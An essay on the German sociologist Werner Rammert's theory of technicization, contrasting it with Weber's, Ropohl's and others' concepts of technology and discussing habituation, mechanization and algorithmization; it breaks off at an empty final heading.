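# Werner Rammert's theory of technicization: technology in things, signs and bodies

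## Technology as a tool, a means or a material thing

Sociologists and philosophers of technology agree that a hammer is technology, but disagree about whether a computer program or a military drill is. The answer depends on the definition, which is harder to settle in German because the word *Technik* covers both what English speakers call technology and what they call technique. German speakers use it for machine tools and computers, and also for ways of meditating, making love or doing sums on paper. The German sociologist Werner Rammert defines something as technical when it follows a fixed schema that reliably repeats an expected effect, whatever its material. His definition therefore includes the hammer, the program and the drill. He calls the practice of putting actions, physical processes or signs into such a schema technicization (*Technisierung*).

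Rammert was born in Oelde in 1949, according to IxTheo's library record *Rammert, Werner 1949-*. He studied sociology and business administration at Bochum, Bielefeld and Northwestern University, held a chair at the Free University of Berlin for most of the 1990s, and moved to the Technical University of Berlin in 1999. Freie Universität Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Werner Rammert* lists research interests ranging from the telephone and the personal computer to robots and video surveillance. He set out the theory in a handful of texts. The earliest is a German essay, "Die Form der Technik und die Differenz der Medien" ("The form of technology and the difference of media"), in *Technik und Sozialtheorie* (1998), a volume he edited. An English counterpart, *Relations That Constitute Technology and Media That Make a Difference*, followed in 1999. In 2006 he wrote an introduction to the sociology of technology,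 and in 2007 he collected it, the 1998 essay and other pieces in a book, *Technik – Handeln – Wissen*. He made only light changes for the second edition (2016).

### Means and ends

On the instrumental view, technology is a means that a human subject uses to reach an end, as when someone uses a hammer to join two boards. German sociologists usually take this idea from Max Weber, a founder of their discipline, whom the engineer and philosopher Günter Ropohl quotes at length in *Technikbegriffe zwischen Äquivokation und Reflexion* (2010). Weber defined the technique of an action as all the means it uses, as opposed to the meaning or purpose at which it ultimately aims. Technique is "rational" when people choose their means deliberately, in the light of experience and reflection, and most rational when they choose them by scientific thinking. Weber added that what counts as technique in a given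 case is "fluid", and his examples range from the technique of prayer to erotic technique.

This definition does not mention machines. A military drill is a sergeant's means of getting a company to move on command, and a program is a clerk's means of finishing the payroll, so both qualify, as a hammer does. The definition also has the important merit of fitting the way people talk, and it explains why the same object can be either an end or a means. Ropohl, although critical of Weber's definition, points out that a car is an end for the workers who build it and a means for the person who drives it. For him, means and ends are paired concepts that make sense only in a particular context of action.

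*Technik und die Dualität von Ressourcen und Routinen* (Schulz-Schaeffer 1999) cites Weber's view that an artifact is intelligible only through the meaning that human action gave to its making and use. Someone who knew nothing about carpentry could not work out from a complete description of a hammer's weight, steel and wood that it is for driving nails. They would have to find out what people do with it. Weber thought that objects and physical processes without any meaning of their own could still be of first-rate importance to sociology, because they prompt human action, result from it, help it or get in its way. But sociologists have to study them through the people who make and use them.

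Schulz-Schaeffer calls this approach the enactment perspective, since it holds that technical objects acquire social significance only when people use them. He counts Rammert, in his writings of 1989 and 1993, among its supporters. Rammert wrote then that only people's dealings with things make technology a relevant social factor, and he called sociologists' fixation on a material concept of technology an obstacle. He therefore began fairly close to Weber, at least on the question of things, and his later criticism of the instrumental view is partly directed at positions close to his own earlier one.

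More recent philosophers have tried to make the instrumental view more exact. Armin Grunwald and Yannick Julliard, and separately Christoph Hubig, treat *Technik* as a concept of reflection. On this view, the word marks an aspect under which people consider procedures, skills and results, above all as means to ends, rather than a class of objects. This is attractive because nobody has to draw a border around technical things. According to Ropohl, however, both accounts add a further condition. Grunwald and Julliard require a technical procedure to be reproducible, and Hubig requires it to be available for use. These additions suggest that even sympathetic philosophers found the means-end relation insufficient to define *Technik*.

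Ropohl thinks that defining technology as a means to an end is far too thin. Meditating to calm oneself, driving a car to cover a distance, appointing a data protection officer and designing a washbasin tap would all qualify, yet he sees almost nothing else that they share beyond the general human urge to get a grip on the world. He thinks the fact that one word covers them all proves little, since the German word *Hahn* means both a tap and a rooster, and no sensible person looks for a deeper unity between the two. But with this analogy he assumes part of what he should prove. Tap and rooster have no working feature in common, whereas the meditator and the driver both rely on a procedure that they expect to work again. Rammert and Ropohl disagree about whether that is enough to place them in one category.

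### Made things

The rival view is that technology consists of material things or artifacts. The sociologist Jost Halfmann (2003), in *Technik als Medium*, describes this as an everyday assumption that some sociologists share. Its defenders differ over how much human activity they count as technology along with the objects.

Ropohl classifies concepts of technology by how much they include. Engineers tend to hold a narrow concept that covers only artificial things. The philosopher Friedrich Dessauer defended this concept explicitly, excluding skill because it belongs to a person and disappears with that person, while the thing remains. Weber's concept is wide and includes any skilful and purposeful routine in any field of human action. Ropohl rejects both as impractical, because the narrow concept leaves out the people who make and use the things, while the wide one covers every kind of human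 action and often neglects the artifact altogether.

His own concept is of middle width and has three parts. Technology comprises:

- the set of useful, artificial, material objects, which he calls artifacts or *Sachsysteme* (systems of things);
- the set of human actions and institutions in which such objects come into being;
- the set of human actions in which people use them.

He adds that engineers can sort the objects by whether they transform, transport or store mass, energy or information. The Association of German Engineers (VDI) adopted the definition in its guideline 3780, on technology assessment. According to the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1989), in *Technische Normen*, no association anywhere had laid down a binding definition of technology before.

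Under Ropohl's test, the hammer, the toolmaker's work and the carpenter's blow all count as technology. Soldiers' movements count as technology in use when they practise loading a rifle, because they are using a material artifact, but not when they practise turning left on an empty square, even if the same sergeant drills them by the same method. A supporter of Rammert would call this an odd place to draw the line. Ropohl could answthat any line looks odd in cases close to it, and that his is at least easy to find.

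Ropohl has two better arguments than convenience. First, he grants that reproducibility is, ideally, a property of artifacts, but people often fail to repeat what they have learned, and they can hardly pass on a skill that rests on tacit knowledge. If technology is interesting because its effects are dependable, this argument implies that artifacts deserve the name much more than trained bodies do. Second, he reminds colleagues who, impressed by the spread of information technology, had begun to describe all technology as immaterial that no computer can make his coffee or transport him. People still deal with matter and energy constantly, and he thinks a theory that treats this as a side issue is no longer a theory of technology.

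He is also modest about what a definition can do, which counts in his favour. He holds that definitions are neither true nor false, only more or less suitable for a purpose. His own merely states which phenomena he means and does not explain them. If he is right, nobody can refute his definition or Rammert's, and a reader has to compare what each helps researchers see and what it leads them to miss.

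Ropohl holds that there is no technology without artifacts. He defines culture as the totality of artifacts and counts only the useful material ones as technical. He sorts the rest into aesthetic artifacts, symbolic ones (systems of signs), cognitive ones (systems of knowledge, interpretation and value) and institutional ones (patterns of social action). A computer is clearly a technical artifact in this scheme, but a program considered apart from any computer looks more like a system of signs, which would make it a symbolic artifact rather than technology.

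Rammert also wants to avoid both extremes. He objects that a concept of technology confined to artifacts excludes techniques of action and of signs, and that one covering every means to a goal erases the difference between the technical and the non-technical. He and Ropohl therefore agree that Weber's concept is too broad and Dessauer's too narrow, but they draw the boundaries of technology differently.

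### Social norms inside machines

Ropohl holds on to material things mostly for an engineer's reasons, while Joerges offers a sociologist's. He starts from Weber's remark that capitalism, once it rested on a mechanical foundation, no longer needed the ethical support of Protestant self-denial. Joerges observes that sociologists had studied the causes and consequences of that change but had paid much less attention to the mechanism itself. He argues that modern societies move large parts of their social structure into machines and then seal the machines. The structure is still there, but citizens no longer notice it, at least for a while.

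A social norm is a shared expectation about behaviour that people regard as legitimate. For Joerges, a technical norm is a social norm that refers to a scientific measurement or a formal procedure. A technical norm about lying would refer to the electrical resistance of the skin, while a non-technical one would refer to a person's credibility. Some technical norms address people, such as a speed limit of 130 kilometres an hour. Others set limits for the environment, such as 600 becquerels per kilogram of reindeer meat. The ones that matter most to his argument apply to devices, such as 220 volts, the pitch of a screw thread and the A4 paper format. He reads these as lasting instructions to the devices themselves, with a claim to legitimacy, and considers it trivial to read them as rules for the engineers who build the devices. A station clock in normal operation runs by itself according to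 a social convention about time, and obeys neither the passengers who read it nor the firm that installed it.

Joerges's main example is a bottle of mineral water. Its label and cap bring together food law, trademark law, a chemical analysis of six ions, a bar code for the supermarket till and a request to recycle. The cap also has a built-in breaking point, which no label mentions but drinkers know by touch. A household washing machine is a bigger case of the same kind. Joerges estimates that it complies with several hundred German industrial standards, not counting those for detergents, textiles, power stations and sewage works. People notice these rules only when something breaks, much as drivers think about the highway code only when somebody violates it.

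If a machine can embody a social norm, a sociologist who studies only people will miss part of society. Schulz-Schaeffer makes the underlying argument by asking why a sequence of events should count as social when people perform it but not when a device produces the same effect. The best-known illustration is the political theorist Langdon Winner's account of some 200 overpasses on Long Island. Winner reported that the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses, which were twelve feet tall, to keep poor and black New Yorkers away from Jones Beach. On this account, the bridges served the same purpose as a segregation rule. Joerges later disputed the story, and Schulz-Schaeffer, writing in 1999, judged the facts unresolved, so the bridges are safer to use as an illustration of the argument than as evidence for it.

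So far this might seem to support Rammert's theory. Joerges himself describes the habit of twisting a cap anticlockwise as a norm inscribed in our hands, and it hardly seems to matter whether such a norm is in a hand or in a screw thread. He also quotes an essay in which Weber argued that machine parts work together under human rules in the same logical sense as draught horses, slaves or free factory workers do. The workers are held in place by psychological pressure, and the machine parts by their physical and chemical properties.

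Joerges nonetheless gives two reasons for treating material technology separately. First, engineers can enlarge and rebuild technical systems abruptly, even ruthlessly, because their professional rules are only loosely tied to political, moral and traditional ones. Few other social arrangements change that way. The second reason bears more directly on Rammert's theory. The American sociologist Charles Perrow had analysed risky technologies by their tight coupling, meaning roughly that an event at one point dependably causes an event at the next. Joerges complains that Perrow failed to distinguish coupling between human actions, between parts of the apparatus and within the natural surroundings. In a nuclear power station, people write, check and revise the rules for operators, equipment and permitted emissions in very different ways. Anyone who lumps these together will have trouble seeing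 how a dangerous technology could be changed. This is a serious warning for a theory that defines technology by its form, but it does not show that the theory is wrong, since its author may still distinguish the materials afterwards.

Joerges sees machines as social structure in material form, with no will of their own. The sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, by contrast, had begun to treat machines as actors.

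Weber, Ropohl and Rammert still disagree on three points. Only Ropohl requires technology to involve a material artifact. Weber defines technology partly by human purposes, and Ropohl keeps a trace of this by requiring artifacts to be useful, but Rammert doubts that anyone's intentions determine what a technology is. Finally, Rammert holds that a fixed schema is what makes something technical. Weber's definition requires no such schema, so a stone that someone picks up once to crack a nut is already a technical means. Ropohl expects artifacts to work repeatedly and dependably but does not make this part of his definition.

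## Rammert's alternative: technicization as a form

Rammert borrowed the word *Technisierung* from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, a philosophy that begins from the way things appear in experience. Husserl meant it as a criticism. In a section heading of *Die Krisis der europäischen Wissenschaften und die transzendentale Phänomenologie* (1936; new edition 2012), he wrote of technicization emptying mathematical natural science of its meaning.

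Husserl thought mathematics began when people counted and measured things they could see and handle, such as apples and fields. In *The Concealment of Meaning*, Zhou (2026) retraces Husserl's account of what happened next. Galileo extended geometry from the shapes of bodies to all their other properties. Nobody can measure warmth directly, as they can length, but warmth makes mercury expand, so a column of mercury can stand in for it. Physicists then looked for formulas connecting such quantities. Meanwhile, mathematicians applied algebraic thinking to algebra itself, until calculation became a game played with symbols according to fixed rules. A person can play it well without knowing what the symbols once referred to, just as a schoolchild can carry the one and get the right sum without knowing why the procedure works.

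Husserl did not object to such procedures in themselves. Zhou points out that Husserl saw arithmetic as a set of technicized methods that make up for a weakness of the human intellect, since they let us write down numbers too large to picture. He objected that scientists had forgotten what their methods rested on and had mistaken their formulas for nature itself. He wanted them to return to the life-world, the world of everyday experience that precedes science, and recover the meaning there.

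Hans Blumenberg, a German philosopher of a later generation, replied to Husserl in a 1963 essay. According to Rammert, Blumenberg argued that people cannot create new worlds without risking estrangement from the familiar one. On this view, the loss that worried Husserl comes with the gain, and better philosophy cannot undo it. Blumenberg also thought that Husserl had overlooked a paradox. Phenomenology is itself a method and, like the sciences, makes people aware that the world could be otherwise, so it is part of the technicization that Husserl criticized. The two men also meant different things by the life-world. According to Held (2012), in *Denken ist Ausnahmezustand*, Blumenberg understood it as a state of mind in which everything is self-evident. If that is right, anyone who asks what a method rests on has already left the life-world, and further questions will not lead back to it.

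Rammert shares Blumenberg's ambivalence about technicization but drops Husserl's talk of crisis. Referring to Blumenberg, his 2006 introduction describes technicization as an increase in effect that people obtain by doing without meaning. Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on the case. Rammert also treats technicization as a matter of degree, so researchers can ask how far people have technicized an activity and whether they are continuing or reversing the process.

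### A schema that runs without meaning

In 1999 Rammert defined technicization as a schematic link from cause to effect that "operates independently from the communication of meaning". He gave three examples. An algorithm solves a complex problem without representing the problem's context. A printing machine prints his text precisely, whatever the text's moral implications. A sharpshooter combines trained perception and movement, and so can kill a person on command without weighing the pros and cons. At this level of the theory, it does not matter that the first is a set of signs, the second a machine and the third a human being.

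The sharpshooter example shows that a neutral definition need not make technicization look harmless. It also shows that "independently" applies only to carrying out the command. Meaning is absent from that step, but the command itself is a communication, and somebody had reasons for giving it.

Rammert ignores the material at this stage because he thinks that every attempt to define technology as a separate region of the world has failed. Greek philosophers contrasted it with nature, which organizes itself, while technology needs a competent person to produce it. Later writers contrasted it with life, with culture and with society. Rammert offers counterexamples to each contrast. Scientists know nature partly through experiments and instruments. A genetically engineered laboratory mouse grows like any other animal, yet a company can patent it. Conversation analysts have found formal rules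 in small talk. Political decisions depend on telephone calls, written documents and data processing, and designers build social conventions into machines.

These examples show only that the old boundaries are blurred, and Rammert needs a stronger result. His own boundary between the technicized and the non-technicized is also blurred, since it is a matter of degree, and he counts that as an advantage. A defender of the contrast between nature and technology could likewise say that the mouse is partly natural and partly technical. The stronger argument for looking at form is that a drill, a mechanism and a calculation have something in common that nobody would find by asking what each is made of.

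### How people technicize something

Rammert lists several operations that turn a loose connection into a technicized one. People simplify a complex set of causes by separating the elements they need, purifying them of everything else and arranging them in a schema. They fix the schema by repeating it or by building it into matter. Finally, they close the system into a black box, which others can use knowing only its inputs and outputs.

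Rammert's book uses the example of waking someone in the morning to show how much social life goes into an ordinary device, but the example also fits these operations well. A parent who wakes a child touches the child, talks and perhaps allows another five minutes. To technicize this, people have to pick out one effect, that the sleeper is awake at a certain time, and discard the tenderness and the bargaining. This leaves the simple rule of making a noise at seven o'clock. Someone could fix the rule by repetition, as a bugler does in a barracks. An alarm clock fixes it in matter by combining clockwork, a buzzer and a time setting. The clock's case closes the system, and the owner needs to know only how to set the alarm and stop it.

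The result is more reliable than the parent and depends less on anyone's mood. Rammert remarks that only small children and lovers still experience being woken as affectionate contact, which is a domestic example of the loss Blumenberg describes. The example also shows why Rammert insists that technicization comes in degrees. A parent who calls "Get up!" at seven every morning has already partly technicized the task.

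### Causes, uses and the technological archive

The steps explain how people make a schema dependable. Rammert's 1999 article adds that causal, use and evaluative relations together constitute a technology. Rammert also calls use relations hermeneutic, because they determine what a technology means.

Causal relations hold between objects, or between objects and the people who work with them, and link an input firmly to an expected output. Rammert thinks that engineers work out this schema of cause and effect after they have got a technology to work, rather than simply reading it off the laws of nature. The airplane required more than an upward current of air, the shape of a wing and somebody's wish to fly. Flying became possible when people who tinkered and experimented arrived at workable designs, combinations of materials and rules for piloting. Rammert also cites the sociologist Harry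 Collins, who studied scientists trying to rebuild an experimental laser at other sites. They succeeded only where at least one member of the original team took part, because the plans did not contain all the experience the work required.

How people use a technology determines what it is in practice. Designers and users have treated the telephone both as a one-way messaging device and as a medium for conversation, and the computer both as a calculating machine and as a means of communication. The inventor's account, the producer's marketing plans and the users' behavior may each suggest a different purpose. Rammert follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in doubting that any of these settles what the technology is "really" for, and he gives most weight to what people do with it.

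Evaluative relations connect a technical practice with other practices and give it a standing among them. To explain them, Rammert uses the idea of the archive, which the art theorist Boris Groys had developed from Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida. When Picasso and other painters took inspiration from African masks, people at first called the results primitive. Collectors and museums later acquired the paintings, and they became masterpieces of modern art, though nobody had proved by a universal standard that they were better than older pictures. Rammert thinks technology works similarly. People are always devising technical practices, most of which matter only locally and soon disappear. Some enter what he calls the technological archive because somebody exhibits them at a trade fair, patents them, teaches them to engineering students or puts them into mass production. This archive is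 the body of practice that a field officially recognizes as its state of the art.

Rammert uses the archive to explain both how techniques are preserved and how they gain recognition, though he could have kept the two apart. If people crack nuts with a stone but never preserve the technique in a tool or a formula, it gets lost and, for Rammert, remains an incident. This fits his requirement of a repeatable schema. The archive also separates legitimate technologies from illegitimate ones, and safe and efficient ones from the rest. But a family's way of curing ham may have been repeatable for generations without official recognition, and it would be strange to deny that it is a technique. Rammert himself calls practices outside the archive "technical", so it seems best to say that preservation makes something a technique others can repeat, while recognition gives it public standing.

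The archive is also a poor guide to whether something works, since a boiler that engineers list as safe may still burst. Rammert can accept this because he does not rely on evaluation alone. He says that causal relations set a limit to the idea that "anything goes". But this limit leaves less room than he suggests for explaining innovation without any criterion of efficiency, because engineers who admit one boiler to the archive and reject another often do so because the second one leaks.

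### The case against the instrumental view

If use and recognition help make a technology what it is, it seems too simple to picture a person with a purpose picking up a suitable means. Rammert first objects that this picture separates the user too sharply from the tool. He asks who the subject is in an atomic power plant. No one directs the plant as a carpenter directs a hammer, and its operators work through instruments that shape what they can perceive and do. Rammert draws on the American philosopher Don Ihde, who describes technics as "a symbiosis of artifact and user within a human action". Ihde also distinguishes direct bodily experience from experience mediated by technology, and Rammert adopts the idea that mediation comes in degrees.

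In *Technik und Handeln*, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer give the more everyday example of a car with an intelligent brake, where the driver, the program and the microchips share control of the action. The driver's foot no longer directly determines what the wheels do. An on-board computer compares the car's speed and weight with the friction at each of the four wheels, and within hundredths of a second it replaces the driver's command with one that will not make the car skid.

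Rammert thinks agency is spread over people and things, although only people can experience their relation to things and reflect on it. He thinks that those who describe technology as a means that has become its own end, whether they welcome or deplore this, repeat the same division between subject and object with the roles reversed.

Rammert takes most of his positive alternative from the American pragmatist John Dewey. As Rammert reads him, Dewey holds that technology does not exist outside its use, and that an object becomes a tool in the same process that turns a hand movement into a technical practice. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer credit Dewey with locating the core of the technical in active experiment with things, people or signs, wherever it yields a fixed relation between an intervention and its effect. This is very close to Rammert's own definition, and it already applies to different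 kinds of material.

Rammert takes his account of how intentions change along the way from Andrew Pickering, who studies scientific practice. Experimenters begin with an aim and meet resistance. They then adjust the apparatus, and often the aim, before trying again. What counts as resistance depends partly on their aim. Pickering calls this process the "mangle", after the old machine for wringing laundry. Rammert concludes that the original intention dissolves into a series of intentions, each a response to the last result.

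A defender of the instrumental view could accept much of this. A power company builds a nuclear plant to sell electricity, whoever is at the controls, and a driver with an intelligent brake still wants to stop. The gap between design and use is not much of a problem for Weber either. In the remark that Schulz-Schaeffer quotes, Weber meant use as well as making, and someone who gossips on a telephone meant for business messages also has a purpose. Rammert's objections do count against a cruder view, in which one person with one fixed aim uses a passive object. They show that purposes are often shared, disputed and changeable, but not that a theory of technology can do without them.

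### Does purpose return by the back door?

Rammert's own wording raises the same doubt, because an effect can be useful or desired only from somebody's point of view. At the end of the 1999 article he writes that the technological form ties people, things and signs together so that people can count on "a useful effect" every time and control it intentionally. In his 2006 introduction he says that people combine techniques for particular purposes, and he sums up technology as the whole set of arrangements that dependably produce desired effects. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer also write of desired effects.

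He has a version without this difficulty. A page or two before the summary in the 2006 text, his definition by a fixed schema mentions only *expected* effects. He then moves from "expected" to "desired" without comment, although the two conditions differ. A driver can expect exhaust fumes as confidently as motion, but wants only the motion. A clock that loses exactly ten minutes a day follows a fixed schema and has a predictable effect, but its owner does not want that effect.

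Purpose also enters earlier, in the steps of technicization themselves. To separate and purify the elements of a process, people must already have some idea of which effect they want to keep. The makers of the alarm clock kept the waking and discarded the tenderness, a choice that the physics of sound did not determine. When Rammert discusses the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, he mentions that making technology involves encapsulating intended effects apart from unintended ones. People can only distinguish the two if they have intentions to begin with.

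The best reply available to Rammert comes from Dewey and Pickering, who argue that people form their ends while working with a technology. He can therefore write of desired effects without assuming that anyone wanted exactly those effects at the start. *Technik als Lebensform* gives this reply some support by describing technologies as media that are neutral with respect to goals. Someone can install electric light in a room before deciding what to do there in the evening, or want to be able to travel anywhere without having a destination in mind.

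This answers the view that a technology has one purpose, fixed in advance by its inventor, and helps explain how people found uses for the telephone that its early promoters had not planned. But technologies still have ends, even when those ends take shape in use. The electric light serves the general end of seeing in the dark, and its owner uses that end to judge whether the bulb has failed. Pickering's experimenters revise their aims repeatedly, yet at each stage they need some aim to tell a success from a resistance.

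Rammert could accept this with little change to his theory. Purposes would then determine which effect people look at and whether the thing is working, while the schema would determine whether it is technical. He would still disagree with Weber about the nutcracker's stone, which has a purpose but no schema. But his view of purpose is closer to Weber's than his criticism of the instrumental view suggests.

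## Bodies, physical things and signs as carriers of technology

Rammert's definition of technology leaves out the material, but he still thinks the material is important. A schema has to be in something, and it matters whether that is a recruit's muscles, a steel cam or a line of code. In the last part of his 1999 article, Rammert therefore asks what technology consists of, and answers with a theory of media.

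### What makes a stuff a medium

Rammert uses the word "medium" more broadly than its usual sense of newspapers and television, following the psychologist Fritz Heider, who wrote about the media of perception in 1926, and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In this broader sense, a medium is a material that takes on a shape easily and then holds it. Sand meets only the first condition. A child can build a wall with it or write a name in it, but neither will last. Cement is better for walls, and wax or paper for writing.

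In Luhmann's terms, the elements of a medium are loosely coupled, so people can arrange them in many ways, and a form couples some of them tightly. Letters can stand in any order until somebody writes a word. A good medium also goes unnoticed, as ink does when someone reads a sentence.

Rammert adds that a material becomes a medium only through use, so the same material can work well for one purpose and badly for another. Sand is unsuitable for a permanent wall, but foundry workers make moulds from damp sand because it keeps its shape long enough for the metal to set.

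Rammert distinguishes three carrier media (*Trägermedien*): human bodies, physical things and symbolic signs. The category of bodies includes perception as well as movement, and the category of physical things includes living matter.

### Habituation, mechanization and algorithmization

Rammert calls technicization in human bodies habituation. Trainers break a movement into small units, remove the unnecessary ones, and drill the rest until the movement takes almost no attention. He points out that labourers who shovel and revue dancers go through much the same process. People can also drill perception, as when an inspector learns to spot a faulty part at a glance.

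Bodies remain flexible, because a trained operator who smells smoke can drop the routine and do something else. But no trainer can link one movement to the next as reliably as an engineer links two parts of a machine. The schema also fails when people become too aware of what they are doing, such as when they think about their feet while running downstairs. Trained bodies are both flexible and less reliable because training suspends a person's attention without removing it.

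Rammert considers mechanization, or technicization in physical things and processes, the most successful kind. Things last, and people can move them, copy them and combine them into large systems, such as a power supply made up of turbines, dynamos, transformers and cables. A car consists of thousands of standard parts, so a garage can replace one without rebuilding the rest. But decisions built into physical things are hard to reverse. Converting a production line is difficult, and moving a whole industry away from the internal combustion engine is far harder.

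Algorithmization is technicization in signs, by breaking instructions into simple, unambiguous steps. People can detach a sign system such as arithmetic from the situations in which it arose and manipulate it by rules alone. Rammert thinks that signs allow the most precise coupling of all and do not wear out, however often people use them. However, people have to work hard to fit the inputs and outputs to the world. To apply a formula to a warehouse, for example, somebody has to describe its contents in numbers and then work out what the result means for the actual crates.

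### One sum in three media

Rammert's simplest example of algorithmization is written addition, in which people arrange numbers in columns. The sum 47 + 38 and its versions for fingers and gears extend his example. The schema is the carrying rule, by which a column that goes past nine starts again from zero and the next column gains one.

On a Japanese abacus, each rod has one bead worth five and four beads worth one. To add 38 to 47, the user sets the tens rod to 4 and the units rod to 7, then adds 3 to the tens, which makes 7. The units rod has no room for another 8, so the user takes 2 off the units and adds 1 to the tens, leaving the rods at 8 and 5. The abacus holds the numbers, but the user's fingers do the carrying, and with training they do it without the user stopping to think.

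In a mechanical adding machine, each digit has a wheel with ten positions. To add 38 to 47, the operator starts with the wheels at 4 and 7 and turns the units wheel forward by eight steps. As that wheel passes from 9 to 0, a pin on it pushes the tens wheel from 4 to 5, so the operator does not need to know about carrying. The units wheel stops at 5, the operator turns the tens wheel forward by three, and the machine shows 85.

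In code, the rule becomes a few instructions. The program starts with the right-hand column and a carry of 0. It adds the two digits and the carry. If the result is 10 or more, it subtracts 10 and sets the carry to 1. Otherwise it sets the carry to 0. It then writes down what remains, moves one column to the left and repeats. The first column gives 7 + 8 + 0 = 15, so the program writes 5 and carries 1. The second gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

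All three follow the same schema but fail in different ways. A tired abacus user makes mistakes but may also notice that somebody has misread a 7 as a 1. The gears wear or jam, and they cannot multiply unless a mechanic rebuilds the machine. The code works the same way every time, but it still produces 85 if one number is in kilograms and the other in pounds.

Like Rammert, the sociologist Wolfgang Krohn argues in *Eine Einführung in die Soziologie der Technik* that the core of technology lies in rules that firmly couple an input to an output. He also notes that one kind of rule can replace another, as when devices take over mental arithmetic. But he divides technology into artifacts, competences and conventions, according to what keeps the rule in force. Artifacts follow causal laws, which hold whether or not anyone uses them. Competences come from practice, and people often cannot put them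 into words, as with riding a bicycle. Conventions, such as stopping at a red light, exist only while people follow them.

Krohn matches each of these with a historical process named after a thinker: Leonardo da Vinci for engineering, Michel Foucault for self-discipline and Max Weber for bureaucracy. He has no separate class for signs and counts algorithms among the artifacts. Rammert has no separate class for conventions, so he would have to divide the red light into a sign and a driver's habit, which leaves out the fine for ignoring it. Krohn's scheme is therefore better for asking why people obey a technical rule, and Rammert's for following one rule from fingers to gears to code.

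### Technical and non-technical cases

Rammert's 2006 introduction contains a table that pairs technical with non-technical cases in each medium. In substance, it reads as follows.

| Carrier medium | Kind of technicization | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily movements | Habituation | Training drill, revue dance, dissection technique | Going for a walk, play, aimless snipping |
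| Physical things | Mechanization | Machine tool, oil refinery, OncoMouse | Jean Tinguely's machine art, rubbish |
| Symbolic signs | Algorithmization | Rhyme scheme, text-editing program, genetic code | Poem, unscripted speech, scribble |

The most instructive pairs in the table involve the same material. An anatomist and a bored student may cut the same tissue with the same scissors, but only the anatomist follows a schema that leads to an expected result. The table also contrasts a poem with a rhyme scheme, though a poem may contain one. Anyone can check whether a sonnet follows its rhyme scheme, but following the scheme isn't enough to make the sonnet good. So the columns seem to separate aspects of things rather than the things themselves.

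This helps reconcile the table, which offers only yes or no, with Rammert's claim that technicization comes in degrees. The table puts going for a walk on the non-technical side, but someone who walks the same four kilometres every evening to lower their blood pressure has technicized the walk to some extent. The table contradicts the theory if it sorts objects into two separate categories, but fits well enough if its columns mark the ends of a scale.

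The moving sculptures that the Swiss artist Tinguely built from motors, wheels and scrap metal are a more awkward case. Some shake or fall apart unpredictably, and it is easy to see why Rammert denies that these are technical. But in a sculpture that runs steadily, the motor turns the belt and the belt turns the wheel just as they would in a workshop. Such a sculpture follows a fixed schema and has the expected effect of producing movement and noise. It differs from a machine tool mainly in being useless. If that puts it in the right-hand column, then Rammert is using purpose to decide what is technical, although his definition by expected effects does not mention purpose.

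### Is this too much technology?

Rammert's concept of technology covers both oil refineries and rhyme schemes, but it does not include "all means and methods" of reaching a goal, a view he associates with the French social theorist Jacques Ellul. He requires a schema, which excludes one-off means such as a stone picked up to crack a nut.

This answers the charge that everything would count as technology, but not the charge that too much would. Shaking hands, saying grace and tying shoelaces all follow fixed patterns with expected effects. Krohn, who defends a broad concept, goes further and asks what in our lives we could call non-technical at all. He even treats walking upright as a technical competence, because children have to practise it. Rammert can reply that a person with a thoroughly trained gait may still stroll about without any schema for where to go. But he needs a way to distinguish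 techniques from mere customs.

Schulz-Schaeffer distinguishes technical regularities from social ones, which rest only on shared habits. He calls something a resource when people can rely on it in advance because they know a formulated rule that describes what it will do. With customs, people can often judge only afterwards whether somebody has acted as is customary. German drivers, for instance, tend to treat the speed limit as the speed to aim for, even when they have plenty of time. Traffic in busy areas would collapse if they did not, yet no regulation requires it. Rammert could use this distinction to exclude most handshakes from technology, but it would also exclude many bodily skills that people pass on by demonstration, because nobody has ever formulated the rules for them.

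The best argument for a broad concept of technology is Rammert's historical one, that trained and coordinated action nearly always came before the corresponding machine. The Egyptians built the pyramids with simple devices: levers, rollers and inclined planes. Their real achievement was to divide and coordinate the work of a great many people, an organization the historian Lewis Mumford called a "megamachine". Later, the division of labour in workshops became a model for machinery. Anyone who reserves the word technology for artifacts, as Ropohl does, can describe this history too, but has to say that technology replaced something that was not technology. In Rammert's view, people moved a schema from one medium to another. Researchers can then ask what people gained and lost by the move, which is a good reason to accept some odd borderline cases.

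### Microchips and mice

Most real technologies use several media at once. Rammert calls such an arrangement of trained people, devices and sign systems a sociotechnical constellation. His first example is microchip production. The designers contribute practised mouse movements and a trained eye for checking. The physical things include silicon presses and photoelectronic equipment, and the signs include chip designs and production schedules. A factory with the equipment but without the schedules or the trained staff would produce few chips.

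His second example is the OncoMouse, a mouse that scientists have given a cancer gene for research. The constellation here consists of trained hands, dissecting instruments, sequencing machines, the mice themselves, genetic codes and pictures of gene sequences. The mouse comes under mechanization in the table, even though it is an animal, because he counts living matter among physical things.

The OncoMouse is only partly technical. In *Lebendiger Körper*, the sociologist Gesa Lindemann (2008) argues that a living organism becomes a technical means when calculable processes needed for an experiment take place inside it. She adopts the historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger's distinction between the technical objects in an experiment, which give the same result every time, and the objects that scientists are still investigating. The mouse's tendency to develop tumours is the technical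 part, and the effect of a new drug on them may be the open question.

Researchers technicize only part of an animal, and the rest of it can interfere with their work. Lindemann observed neurobiologists who worked with macaques and found that the length of a doctoral project depended partly on how quickly two monkeys learned the task and how long they stayed motivated. When a monkey lost interest, the researcher could no longer access the part of the brain under study. So for animals, too, it makes more sense to ask how far and in what respect people have technicized them than to assign them to a single category.

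The genetic code is a harder case because Rammert's 2006 summary definition requires more than dependable and desired effects. People must also have set up the causal arrangement creatively and artificially, and its effects must result from its form, functioning and fixation in carrier media. The code in the cell has a fixed schema and works reliably, but nobody set it up, since cells were translating DNA into proteins long before people existed.

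Rammert cannot save the entry "genetic code" by dropping the word "artificially". The tides also follow a fixed schema with expected effects, so they would then count as technology along with the tide mill. A more charitable interpretation is that "genetic code" means the notation biologists use, which belongs among the signs. In the same text, Rammert mentions the codes of genes alongside the periodic table, which chemists made, although they did not make the elements. A gene that scientists have inserted into a mouse is also artificial, but it is a molecule, so it belongs with the mouse among physical things.

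Lindemann's account explains why it is tempting to treat the natural code as an example of technology. She regards technology as something made, but thinks it can connect to the "grown" apparatus of a living body because that apparatus is also calculable. Genetic engineers rely on the cell's own code in this way, building on something that works like a technology but is not one.

### One carrier or three?

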